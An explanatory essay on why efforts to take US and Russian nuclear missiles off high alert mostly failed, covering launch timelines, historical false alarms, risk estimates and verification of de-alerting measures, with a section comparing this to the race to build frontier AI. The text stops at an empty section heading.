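# Why efforts to take nuclear weapons off high alert mostly failed, and what that suggests for slowing the AI race

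## What does it mean to take nuclear weapons off alert, and why compare it with an AI race?

A nuclear weapon's alert status describes how soon its crew can launch it after an order. The United States and Russia always keep many of their long-range missiles ready to launch within minutes. De-alerting is a reversible change that keeps a weapon in service but makes it take much longer to launch. Since the end of the Cold War, former officials, scholars and independent commissions have proposed many such changes so that no leader would have to judge within minutes whether a warning of attack is real. Governments rejected most of the proposals, though they took a few steps, notably in 1991.

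The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 of the world's roughly 12,200 nuclear warheads were on ballistic missiles at high alert in January 2026. Nearly all of those were Russian or American. The EastWest Institute's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alert* (2009), which came out of a seminar of US and Russian experts, roughly ranks alert levels by how long a weapon takes to launch: minutes on high alert, hours on medium alert, several days on low alert, and about weeks or so once de-alerted. British submarine missiles, then at several days' notice, were on low alert by that scale. Critics call the fastest state "hair-trigger alert". *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, by Brown and Lewis, reports that US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the American nuclear forces, prefers "day-to-day alert" and objects that the critics' phrase leaves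 out the safeguards.

### From a Russian launch to an American reply

The Congressional Research Service estimates that Russian land-based missiles would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and that missiles from a submarine close to the American coast would take about half that. The United States would have only that long to act before the warheads landed.

Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how warning of a missile attack would reach the president. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. The data go to STRATCOM, to the joint US-Canadian air defence command and to a command centre in the Pentagon, where warning crews make a first judgement of how confident they are that the attack is real. If their confidence is high enough, an emergency conference begins, and increasingly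 senior people join it. In a massive surprise attack, the officer in charge would probably bring in the president immediately, only minutes after the launch.

Ground radars would detect the missiles about ten minutes into the flight. Because radar and infrared sensors work on different physical principles, a radar sighting would be an independent check on the infrared warning. But a president under pressure might decide before the radar data arrives.

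The head of STRATCOM would then describe the options, which a military aide carries in a briefcase called the "football". Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, says this briefing may shrink to 30 seconds in some high-threat situations. The president can choose a prepared option, ask for a new one or wait. Planners can put together a small new strike fairly quickly, but not one with hundreds of weapons. Advisers may object, but the president doesn't need anyone's consent.

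To order a strike, the president proves his identity with a code from a card. The Pentagon command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which Knight-Boyle reckons it could prepare and send within a minute. Launch crews compare the codes in the message with codes from their own safes. Missile crews on land enter the number of the war plan, unlock the missiles and turn their keys. After that nobody can recall or disarm the missiles.

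Sources differ slightly on how long the crews need to launch. Knight-Boyle gives two minutes for missiles in silos and about 15 for those on submarines. Brown and Lewis give two minutes for silos and 12 for submarines, and the EastWest Institute gives four and 12. Blair writes that as many as 400 silo missiles could be launched in under five minutes from the president's order, but that includes the time it takes to send the order.

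The bigger disagreement is over decision time, the span between a warning and the last moment the president still has a choice. Brown and Lewis calculate that taking two or twelve minutes off thirty leaves 28 or 18 for detecting the attack, assessing it, briefing the president and deciding. They put the president's share at twelve minutes at most, a figure from a 2012 commission of the disarmament group Global Zero. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who expect less than ten. Blair says it could be six minutes or less in some situations. Jeffrey Lewis, writing alone in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, subtracts the time it takes to establish that an attack is under way and to launch the silo missiles, and finds that at most two or three minutes remain.

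These numbers rest on different assumptions about how long the checking takes, and no public evidence shows which is right. Twelve minutes is probably the maximum, and it applies to missiles launched from Russian soil. If the attack came from a nearby submarine, all the other steps together would have to fit into 13 minutes, even with the fastest silo crews.

### Why the missiles stand ready

The official reason is deterrence, the idea that an enemy who is sure of retaliation will not attack. This only works if a first strike cannot destroy the means of retaliating. Brown and Lewis trace the Cold War worry about such a "bolt from the blue" to the surprise attacks that brought the Soviet Union into the Second World War in June 1941 and the United States in December.

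A missile silo cannot move, so an enemy can find it and aim at it in advance. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What is Hair-Trigger Alert?* (2014) explains that keeping the missiles ready to launch would let the United States fire them before Soviet warheads arrived, and that this was supposed to deter the Soviet Union from attacking.

As arsenals grew, planners worried less about losing all their weapons and more about losing the people and communications needed to launch them. A few explosions could kill a country's leaders and cut its cables and satellite links, leaving many missiles intact but no one able to order their launch. To guard against this, the United States built bunkers and flying command posts. The Soviet Union went further and in 1985 deployed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system of rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast the launch order to any surviving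 missiles.

Submarines at sea are different because an enemy has great trouble finding them. They are the main part of what strategists call a survivable force, meaning weapons and a command system that could still retaliate after an enemy struck first. Blair points out that submarines can wait months for an order. The pressure to launch quickly therefore comes from the silos and command posts, and a country that relied on neither would face far less of it. Russia was badly placed in this respect when the EastWest Institute held its seminar. Most of its warheads were in silos, its mobile missiles spent most of their time in fixed shelters, and its radars would have given about 15 minutes' warning.

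Defenders of the American posture see other uses for speed. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study Congress requested, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) list three: answering an enemy's limited nuclear strike before it launches more, destroying enemy weapons before the enemy uses them, and firing American weapons before they are lost. The half-hour limit applies mainly to the third. A reply to a limited strike in a regional war could take hours or a few days.

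### "Always" and "never"

A nuclear force must always be able to fire when the president orders it, even during an attack, but its weapons must never go off by accident, because of a mistake, or on the order of someone without authority. Brown and Lewis call the tension between these demands the "always/never dilemma", a term they take from the political scientists Peter Stein and Peter Feaver.

The launch procedure for silo missiles shows how engineers try to serve both demands at once. The National Park Service says the two launch switches in a former Minuteman control centre were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both keys, and that a launch also needed a second "vote" from another crew or from an aircraft. Even two officers working together could not start a war on their own. But according to Knight-Boyle, five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 missiles and two votes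 are enough, so the missiles would still fly if three crews refused.

Keys and codes cannot protect against a valid order that a president gives in response to a false warning. False alarms have happened, and the only defence against acting on one is to spend longer checking, which is hard to do when weapons must be ready to launch instantly.

### Having the option and planning to use it

Launch on warning means launching after sensors report an attack but before the incoming warheads land. The alternative is to ride out the attack, which means absorbing the strike before deciding whether and how to retaliate. American officials prefer to call launch on warning "launch under attack", and the terms are often confused. Some of the experts in the EastWest Institute seminar reserved "launch on warning" for a more aggressive option, a strike ordered when the enemy seems committed to attacking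 but has not yet fired.

A government can keep the ability to launch on warning without intending to use it, and American officials say this is their position. Chambers and colleagues stress that a president can always decline to fire and keep gathering information. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that nothing requires a launch when sensors report incoming missiles, and that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on such a launch.

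Critics reply that practice differs from official policy. General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, said that official policy assumed the country could absorb a first wave, but that the officers who ran the system never accepted this and built one that pushed the president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Blair, who quotes him, thought this was still true in 2018. Both accounts can be true, because a president may be free to wait and still find that the briefing, the prepared options and the expectations of everyone on the line make waiting the hardest choice. This matters for de-alerting because a physical change to the missiles would remove the option to launch under attack, whereas under a new policy people would only be told not to count on it.

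### De-alerting and the measures it resembles

The Union of Concerned Scientists has proposed a clear case of de-alerting. Every American missile silo has a safety switch that maintenance crews use to prevent a launch while they are inside. The proposal is to turn the switch to "safe" in every silo and leave it there. The missiles would stay in service, but someone would have to go to each silo to make its missile ready to launch again. Several other measures sound like de-alerting but do something else.

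Deactivation, unlike de-alerting, takes a weapon off alert with no plan to return it, because the weapon is due for retirement or destruction. In 1997 the United States and Russia agreed to deactivate, by the end of 2003, the missiles that the START II treaty would have eliminated. They were to remove the warheads and store them separately, which some de-alerting proposals also involve.

Arms reductions change how many weapons a country has deployed, but not how quickly it can launch the rest. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) records that the 2010 New START treaty reduced US and Russian strategic forces until it expired in February 2026. The treaty did not increase the time needed to launch the remaining missiles.

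Detargeting removes target coordinates from a missile or sets them to open ocean. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to do this in 1994. It doesn't make a launch take longer, because American crews load targets as part of the normal launch sequence. It is still useful because a missile launched by accident would land in the sea, though Brown and Lewis consider such an accident extremely unlikely.

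### The race to build stronger AI

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compete to build the next one. The companies want customers and revenue, and governments care which country leads because they expect it to gain economic and military power. A company or state has a racing posture when it is ready to train and deploy stronger AI as fast as it can because it expects its rivals to do the same.

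AI developers now use their current models to help build the next ones, so each improvement can speed up work on its successor. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of this loop. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading competitor in the race. He wants the industry to adopt pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work has time to catch up. But the loop also discourages delay, because a company that waits three months may end up more than three months behind.

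This leads to the argument that nobody can slow down alone. A company that does so risks losing business to its rivals while they keep advancing the frontier, and a government that holds back its own companies fears losing the lead to another country. Amodei's plan follows this logic. Anthropic committed on its own only to the first step, which gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. The second step limits the pace of progress and depends on agreement among companies in democratic countries. Some of that agreement would need government help to be legal. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, where checking compliance would be hard. A company has an obvious interest in believing that it cannot stop, so its claim that it can't is weak evidence.

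An AI race resembles nuclear alert in this mutual dependence. The United States keeps missiles ready to launch within minutes largely because Russian missiles could arrive within thirty, and Russia reasons the same way about American ones. An AI developer hurries because the others are hurrying. The timescales are very different, minutes in one case and months in the other, and so are the things at risk if one side falls behind. But in both cases, each party might be safer if they all slowed down. Can they slow down together, and would they keep to the slower pace the first time one suspected another of speeding up again?

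## How dangerous is it to have only minutes to decide?

The case for de-alerting rests mainly on false alarms. Warning systems in both countries have reported attacks that weren't happening, and advocates fear that a leader with only minutes to check will someday believe such a report. How worrying this is depends on how close past false alarms came to causing a launch and what prevented it.

Officers dismissed most false alarms early. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes three levels of conference call that American officers used to judge a possible attack. Duty officers at the command posts began with a missile display conference. If the head of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the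 chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The president would join only at the last level, the missile attack conference. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 display conferences about possible threats to North America, on top of some 3,700 routine ones. They held four threat assessment conferences in that period and had never held a missile attack conference.

An alarm can frighten the people who handle it even if it never reaches the president. The first of the four conferences, on 3 October 1979, began when a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, an aide to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call about it at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he later told Brzezinski that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining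 four or five minutes".

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack from a computer test appeared on the live displays of NORAD and other command centres. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, saw that something was wrong, because the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in under six minutes. Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a report that Odom forwarded with his memorandum *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

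Ten fighters still took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown told Carter that they had not. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* reports that missile crews were notified of the supposed attack and nuclear bombers prepared for takeoff. Brown had better access to the facts, but he also had a reason to be reassuring. The cause is less certain than the usual story of a technician loading the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and that it might have been human error, computer error or both.

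The next serious alarm came at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when SAC's display showed two submarine missiles, and soon 200. Brown's second report to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), gives the timings. SAC ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines in less than two minutes. The Pentagon's display also began to show missiles twelve minutes into the alarm, but NORAD's screens never showed any. The alarm escalated as far as a threat assessment conference and lasted 32 minutes.

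Hart and Goldwater traced it to a faulty chip in the equipment that turned NORAD's findings into messages. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. On 6 June engineers ran the same set-up to find the fault, and the false warning came back. A software fix installed after the first alarm failed to catch it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This time officers went no further than a display conference, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

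One of these alarms may have come closer to the president than the conference levels suggest. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, later defence secretary, in which Odom wakes Brzezinski to report an all-out attack. Brzezinski is a minute away from phoning Carter when Odom calls again to say other warning systems show nothing. The Archive dates this to 9 November 1979. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits better because that alarm came at night.

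### The Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported five American missiles in flight. It had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket engines. Checks found the satellite working properly, so procedure called for the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack. But within minutes he reported a false alarm, before he could know that it was one. He relied partly on instinct and partly on the thought that the United States was unlikely to start a war with only five missiles.

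The alarm came at a bad time. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, and *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) notes that the United States was openly planning to put new missiles in Europe. Still, the popular story that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war goes too far. He kept the alarm from moving up a level, but he had no power to order a launch. According to Chatham House, the British think tank, a report from him of a real attack could have led to a preliminary command, which would have prepared the chain of command to pass on a launch order. Leaders would still have had to give that order, and by some accounts they would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

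The 1995 alarm did reach a head of state. On 25 January, Russian radar crews saw a rocket rising off the coast of Norway, in waters from which an American submarine could hit Moscow within 15 minutes. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) gives the alarming account of what followed. As the rocket's stages separated, it began to look like several missiles. President Yeltsin spoke to his advisers by telephone while holding the briefcase from which he could authorise a launch. It had never been activated in an emergency before. After about eight minutes, only a few minutes before the deadline for a response, officers worked out that the rocket was heading out to sea. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews.

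There are reasons to doubt that this came close to war. Relations were good, which made Russian officials sceptical that it was an attack, and their satellites showed no other launches. Activating the briefcase lets a president consult and, if necessary, give an order, but it doesn't show that Yeltsin was inclined to give one. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that Russia put its nuclear forces on full alert, whereas Blair and colleagues mention only the briefcase and the telephone calls. Their article also includes a timeline that starts with the real events and continues into a fictional nuclear war, which probably made it harder for readers to tell the two apart. It is fair to conclude that a harmless rocket set off the procedure for a nuclear decision, but not that Yeltsin came close to ordering a launch.

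### Why a leader might feel pushed to launch

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued that vulnerable command systems push leaders towards launching on warning, whatever their official policy. He, Feiveson and von Hippel started from the war plans, in which each country wanted to be able to answer a nuclear attack by hitting the full range of the other's military targets, including its nuclear forces. Each would have to destroy thousands of targets quickly, a job almost as large as a first strike.

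Neither country could count on doing this after an attack had landed, because the attack would target silos, command posts and the political leadership. The United States would still have its submarines, but perhaps not the people and communications to direct them. So both militaries planned and practiced launching after they detected an attack but before it landed. A leader who chose to wait after a warning would be departing from the rehearsed plan. If either side launched by mistake, the other's forces would be ready to respond just as fast.

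Blair and colleagues thought the pressure was worse in Russia. In 1997 Russia usually had only two of its 26 missile submarines on patrol, and its generals apparently feared that only tens of missiles would survive an American attack. With Western submarines about 2,000 miles from Moscow, Russia had to detect an attack, decide and send out the order in less than 15 minutes, and only a third of its modern warning radars worked.

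Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, accepts the official distinction between having the option to launch on warning and planning to use it. Ford, a former US arms control official, points out that both countries spent billions on survivable forces so that they wouldn't have to choose between using their weapons and losing them. But he also wants to strengthen command systems and missile defences to make riding out an attack a credible option, "arguably for the first time in decades". This concedes much of Blair's premise. They disagree mainly about the remedy, since Ford would protect the command system and leave the missiles on alert.

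Blair's argument is therefore stronger for some countries and dates than for others. The US government said in 2015 that its command system and its submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack. If that is true, and an American president believes it when a warning comes, he has much less reason to hurry than a Russian president had in 1997.

### Accidents that safeguards cannot remove

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued more generally that some technologies will produce serious accidents however carefully people run them. These technologies are complex, so small faults combine in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot understand at first. They also have no slack, so the consequences spread before anyone has worked out what is wrong. Such accidents may be rare, but better parts or staff won't eliminate them because they come from the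 design itself.

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this theory to nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety*. Adding safeguards may not solve the problem Perrow described, because every safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest. In the alarms of June 1980, the message full of zeros was itself a safeguard, meant to prove that the lines worked. The second alarm came from the search for the cause of the first. Hart and Goldwater found that the Pentagon's duty officer had called the threat assessment conference on 3 June partly to end the incident, by making sure everyone knew there was no attack. Under standing procedures, the call led Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for takeoff, and the aircraft left after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

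Sagan also doubted that military organisations learn enough from their mistakes. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he complained that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape rather than the design of the system, and persuaded themselves that it was foolproof. Brown's reports lend this some support. In November 1979 he assured Carter that new rules on test computers had eliminated the possibility of another such incident. He was probably right about test computers, but within seven months a different fault made the screens show incoming missiles again. This time he warned Carter to expect more false alarms. In 1985 Congress's auditors reported in GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that false alarms had continued.

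The military sometimes added to the time pressure itself. The Union of Concerned Scientists cites reports that warning crews in two American false alarms lost their posts because they took eight minutes to sort out confusing data. De-alerting would give people hours or days to find the fault behind a false signal, though it would not prevent such signals.

### What a near miss proves

Defenders of high alert take the same incidents as evidence that the system works, because people have caught every false alarm so far. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war in June 1980, saying that people had corrected the machines' error. Starting a bomber's engines helps it escape an attack but does not send it to a target. Before any missile could be launched, the alarm would have had to go through further conferences to reach the president, the president would have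 had to order a strike, and several crews would have had to check the codes and act together.

This is a good reply to the fear that a faulty chip could start a war by itself. But codes and crews cannot stop a valid order based on a false warning, so the checks made before the president decides matter most.

Those checks worked for different reasons. In 1979 and 1980 the errors arose in computers, and officers could expose them by looking at the sensors. More time would have made little difference. In 1983 the sensor was at fault, and Petrov had to rely on his judgement. In 1995 the radar correctly detected a rocket, and only several more minutes of tracking showed where it was going. The case for longer decision time is therefore stronger for alarms like the last two, where checking other instruments may not show whether an attack is under way.

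Sagan called the difficulty of interpreting such events "the catch 22 of close calls", a phrase Ford also uses. Every near miss contains both a failure and a recovery, so people who focus on the failures conclude that luck will run out, while those who focus on the recoveries conclude that the safeguards are sound. The record of many alarms and no launches fits both views.

The four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 are too few to show how likely such a conference was to go on to the president. If the chance were one in three, four in a row would still stop short of the president, as these did, about one time in five. If it were one in a thousand, they would stop short almost every time.

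A better measure of the danger is how many barriers were left and whether they would fail together. The Union of Concerned Scientists accepts that only one or two things went wrong in past incidents, and that most of those incidents posed no serious risk. A crisis could change this, because people who already expect an attack are more likely to believe a warning, which weakens every human check at once. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, draws on Sagan to argue that accidents are more likely to happen in a crisis and more likely to escalate. The alarms of 1979 and 1995 came in fairly calm periods, so they are weak evidence about how the system would cope in a crisis.

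### Putting a number on the danger

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated the yearly probability that the United States or Russia launches in response to a false warning. They broke the event into steps: a false signal appears, officers treat it as serious, it reaches the leader, and the leader launches. They multiplied the yearly rate of each kind of false signal by the probability of every later step, then added the results.

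The study took its alarm rates from American records for 1977 to 1983 and assumed that the Russian system behaves in roughly the same way. It put the most likely frequency of a US-Russian crisis at one every 50 years. Some steps, such as a president ordering a launch on a false warning, have never happened. For these, it first treated every probability from zero to one as equally likely, then adjusted for the number of times the step could have happened but did not. A computer drew 10,000 sets of values from the resulting ranges.

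Decision time matters most in the crisis part of the model, where even a low-level alarm may reach the leader if nobody resolves it in time. If false alarms take *y* minutes to resolve on average and the leader has *w* minutes, the chance that an alarm outlasts the decision time is e^(−*w*/*y*). If the leader has three times the average resolution time, that chance is about 5%. Doubling the leader's time cuts it to about 0.25%, so on these assumptions a few extra minutes can make an unresolved alarm much less likely.

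The median estimate was 0.9% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. When Barrett and colleagues assumed that leaders would believe a false warning only during a crisis, the median fell to 0.3% and the range was 0.001% to 5%.

If the yearly risk were constant, the chance of getting through 40 years without a mistaken launch would be about 99% at the bottom of the main range, 70% at the median and 5% at the top. The absence of such a launch over four decades is evidence against the highest figures, but it doesn't show whether the median is too high. The median depends partly on the starting assumption about events that have never happened, which tends to raise the estimate when there is little data. The model also leaves out many ways the system could fail, which lowers the estimate. Barrett and colleagues advise giving more weight to the ranges and trends than to any particular value.

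The estimates are more useful for comparing remedies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. If each lowered its alert level half the time, it would fall to 0.5%. The second result follows almost directly from the assumption that a false alarm cannot cause a launch while the weapons are at lower alert. The model also covers only launches on false warnings, so it cannot be used to test the main objection to de-alerting, which is that putting weapons back on alert in a crisis would itself be dangerous.

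## How would the weapons have been slowed, and could the other side have checked?

The safety gained from lowering alert levels depends on what crews do to the weapons and how long that would take to undo. In 1997 Blair and colleagues proposed a plan for both countries. The United States would move first, without waiting for a treaty, in the hope that Russia would follow. American crews would disable about 500 Minuteman III missiles in their silos and put the warheads of the 50 larger MX missiles into storage. Submarines at sea would need at least 24 hours to prepare a launch, and most would stay out of range of Russian targets. In return, Russia would immobilise many of its silo missiles, keep its missile submarines at 24 hours' notice and disable its truck-mounted launchers for at least a few hours. Blair and colleagues thought the two countries could finish most of this within a year or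 two.

A detailed rebuttal came the next year from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, Bailey and Barish (1998) objected that most of the proposals were really early retirements or one-sided cuts. This is partly true, since the MX missiles were already due for retirement, so storing their warheads would have been deactivation, and the plan also halved the number of warheads on each American submarine missile. But the United States meant to keep its Minuteman IIIs and most of its submarines, and slowing those down would have been de-alerting in the strict sense.

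Two other works cover a wider range of measures. In *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, Karas (2001) estimated what each measure would cost, how long it would take to undo and what outsiders could see. Karas wrote the study for Sandia National Laboratories, which also works on American weapons. Blair returned to the subject as sole author in *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, written for a 2007 conference.

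| Measure | What crews do | Time to undo | What the other side could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety switch | Turn a key in each silo so that a launch signal cannot ignite the engine | Half a day to four days for the whole American force | Almost nothing from outside |
| Blocked silo lid | Remove the device that drives the lid open, or pile earth or rocks on top | Hours per silo with a crane or bulldozer; less with explosives, according to Bailey and Barish | A mound, but not whether it is real |
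| Guidance parts | Take out the battery that powers guidance in flight, or the guidance unit | Hours to days for small parts; perhaps weeks for guidance units | Inspectors could check a sample of missiles, but might miss a backup part |
| Flat cover | Put a flat cover on the missile in place of its nose cone | Hours to days, according to Karas | The cover, when the lid is open |
| Submarine at reduced readiness | Leave some launch preparations undone, or leave out electronic parts | 18 to 24 hours | Submarines in port, but not the readiness of those at sea |
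| Mobile launcher | Disable the launcher or alter the garage it can fire from | At least a few hours | Launchers at their bases, but not those hidden in the field |
| Warheads stored near missiles | Move warheads to neighbouring silos or launch tubes | Days to weeks, according to Blair | Empty missiles, if both countries agree to monitoring |
| Warheads stored in depots | Move warheads to central stores | Weeks to months | Large-scale removal or reloading, and empty missiles on inspection |

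### Measures that take hours or days to undo

The simplest method is the safety switch. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Simple Method for Taking U.S. Land-Based Nuclear Missiles Off High Alert* (2015), turning its key breaks the circuit that would ignite the missile's first stage, but the launch crew, several miles away, can still monitor the missile. A team sent to turn the switch back has to wait an hour at each silo for a security plug in the entrance hatch to open. Blair allowed an hour for preparation and travel, then an hour and a half per silo. With two teams for every ten missiles, each team would need about nine hours to visit its five silos. Blair himself estimated about half a day for the whole force.

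US Strategic Command said in 1994 that changing the alert status of its 580 missiles would take about four days. It could be quicker, since in 1991 crews needed no more than two days to switch 450 older Minuteman IIs to safe. But those crews were taking missiles off alert in a calm period, and Blair's estimate for putting them back assumes that 90 trained teams would be available at once.

Almost no outsider could tell how the switch was set. Workers reach it through a small hatch, so the heavy silo lid stays shut, and a team arriving to turn the key would look much like a team arriving to do repairs. Bailey and Barish thought verification would be virtually impossible even with constant, intrusive surveillance. Blair claimed only "a modest degree of verification" for the switch, so the two sides disagreed little on this point.

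Russian experts said their country had nowhere to store large numbers of warheads, so they looked for ways to disable its silo missiles without removing the warheads. One idea was to remove the device that drives the silo lid open, so that only a large crane could lift it. Another was to take out the guidance battery. A third was to replace the pointed nose cone with a flat cover, which would shelter the warheads but keep the missile from flying.

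All of these ideas have weaknesses. A crew in a hurry could blow a blocked lid open. Karas doubted that a satellite could tell a real pile of rocks from a fake one, and he wanted engineers to check whether the missiles really could not fly without their nose cones. An inspector who saw that a battery was missing could not be sure the missile had no second one unless its owner revealed the design. Crews would also have to clear blocked lids for every repair, which would burden Russia more than the United States because Russia's ageing liquid-fuelled missiles needed more work. Bailey and Barish added that cutting a missile's power might make it less reliable, much as a light bulb tends to fail when someone switches it on.

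American submarines already spent part of their time at sea at lower readiness. In 1997 about half of those at sea were on the way to their launch stations, and their crews would have needed about 18 hours to reach full alert, partly because they had to remove plates from the launch tubes. Blair and colleagues proposed that most of them stay at that lower readiness. For a longer delay, American crews could take out the missiles' guidance systems and keep them on board. Russian crews could not do this, because they cannot reach their missiles from inside the vessel. Blair later suggested sending American submarines on patrol without electronic devices called inverters on their launch tubes, which would add about 24 hours.

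Bailey and Barish pointed out that a crew could quickly refit the missing parts if they were kept on board, but if they were on land, the submarine would have to surface or return to port to fetch them, and an enemy could then find it. They also rated the chance of verifying a submarine's readiness as nil. Blair and colleagues had admitted that neither country could determine the status of the other's submarines at sea without elaborate arrangements.

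Russia's truck-mounted missiles pose a similar problem. Their garages have sliding roofs, so a crew can fire without driving out. Crews could alter the roofs or disable the launchers, but Karas warned that the trucks must still be able to drive away, since a parked launcher is easy to destroy. Inspectors could examine launchers at their bases, but the safety of those in the field depends on keeping their locations secret. Sandia National Laboratories' *De-Alerting Strategic Ballistic Missiles* (1999) concluded that silo missiles are the easiest to verify, mobile missiles are harder, and submarines may be impossible to monitor without making them more vulnerable. The pressure to launch quickly comes largely from the silos, so the difficulty of monitoring the other missiles is less of a setback for de-alerting than it sounds.

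### Catching a secret reload

Removing warheads from silo missiles takes longer to reverse and is easier to see. Karas estimated that it would add hours or days to the launch of a single missile, but weeks or months to the launch of tens or hundreds. Inspectors could also build on existing checks. START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced US and Soviet strategic forces, already allowed each side ten visits a year to count the warheads on the other's missiles.

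Edenburn and Trost (2000), in *Ballistic Missile Silo Door Monitoring Analysis*, calculated how well such visits would work. In their example, Russia has removed the warheads from 154 SS-18 missiles, its largest, and secretly starts putting them back. Each missile takes 12 hours and crews finish eight a day, so the job takes about 19 days. At ten visits a year, inspectors would make on average about half a visit in that time, and they might well pick a missile that still had no warheads. They would have a slightly less than 25% chance of discovering the reloading before it was complete. The first visit after that would certainly reveal it, but all the missiles would already be armed.

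Inspectors would need to make about 2,000 visits a year, or more than five a day, to have a 90% chance of catching the reloading before 30 missiles were armed. Satellites cannot see into a closed silo, so they would have to photograph it while crews were working. If crews reloaded eight missiles a day and spent 12 hours on each, only about four of the 154 silos would be open at any moment. Edenburn and Trost found that the same 90% chance would take roughly 9,000 satellite images a year. They estimated that the visits would cost about $20 million a year and the images $46 million. A nuclear power could afford either, but five visits a day to its missile silos would be a heavy demand on any military.

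Sensors on the silo lids would work better. They would record every opening and reveal any tampering, and inspectors could read them on random visits or remotely. Nobody can put a warhead back without opening the lid, so if the lid has stayed shut, the missile still has no warhead. Blair and colleagues had suggested something similar in 1997, with electronic seals that would report by satellite if someone put a missing part back. Lid sensors would also show if crews had put back a nose cone, or any guidance part they can reach only by opening the lid. They would not reveal someone turning the safety switch, because workers reach it through the other hatch.

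Bailey and Barish thought a country might cheat even under continuous, intrusive monitoring. This looks too pessimistic for silo missiles. Edenburn and Trost studied missiles waiting to be scrapped, but their arithmetic applies equally to missiles a country means to keep. Their results depend heavily on how fast they assumed crews could reload, and slower crews would be easier to catch.

### The risk in going deeper

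Sensors on known silos cannot find warheads that a country has hidden elsewhere. Monitoring the official stores would not help much either, as Karas noted, because crews could arm the missiles with spares from another site. Hidden weapons also matter more as de-alerting goes deeper. An attacker would need at least 450 warheads to destroy those spread over 450 silos, but might need only five if the same warheads were stored in five depots.

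Bailey and Barish made this argument in 1998, warning that an enemy could cripple American retaliation with only a few weapons. By 2007 Blair, the best-known advocate of de-alerting, largely agreed. He wrote that deeper de-alerting is easier to verify, but that the deeper it goes, "the more critical this verification process becomes". He set several conditions for moving warheads to depots. Inspectors would have to account for every warhead, and Britain, France and China would have to take part. Strict rules would have to govern any return to alert, and conventional forces might need limits too, since one country could use them to disrupt another's reloading. The depots would also have to withstand a small nuclear attack, so Blair suggested using empty missile silos.

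As a compromise, he also proposed that the United States keep 225 unarmed Minuteman missiles in their silos and put their warheads in 225 empty silos next to them. Submarines would carry missiles in some launch tubes and the warheads in others. Rearming the missiles would take days to weeks, but an attacker would still face hundreds of separate targets on land. The arrangement suits silos better than submarines, which might have to surface or dock before their crews could do this work.

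The 1997 plan reduced the danger differently, by leaving many warheads on submarines. After all its steps, six American submarines with up to 576 warheads would have remained hidden at sea, about a day from being ready to launch. An attack on silos or depots could not have destroyed them. Russia would have had fewer hidden warheads, with between 128 and 400 on two submarines and a few more on trucks in the field. Russia would therefore have worried more about hidden American weapons than the United States would have about Russian ones.

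### Accidents, theft and money

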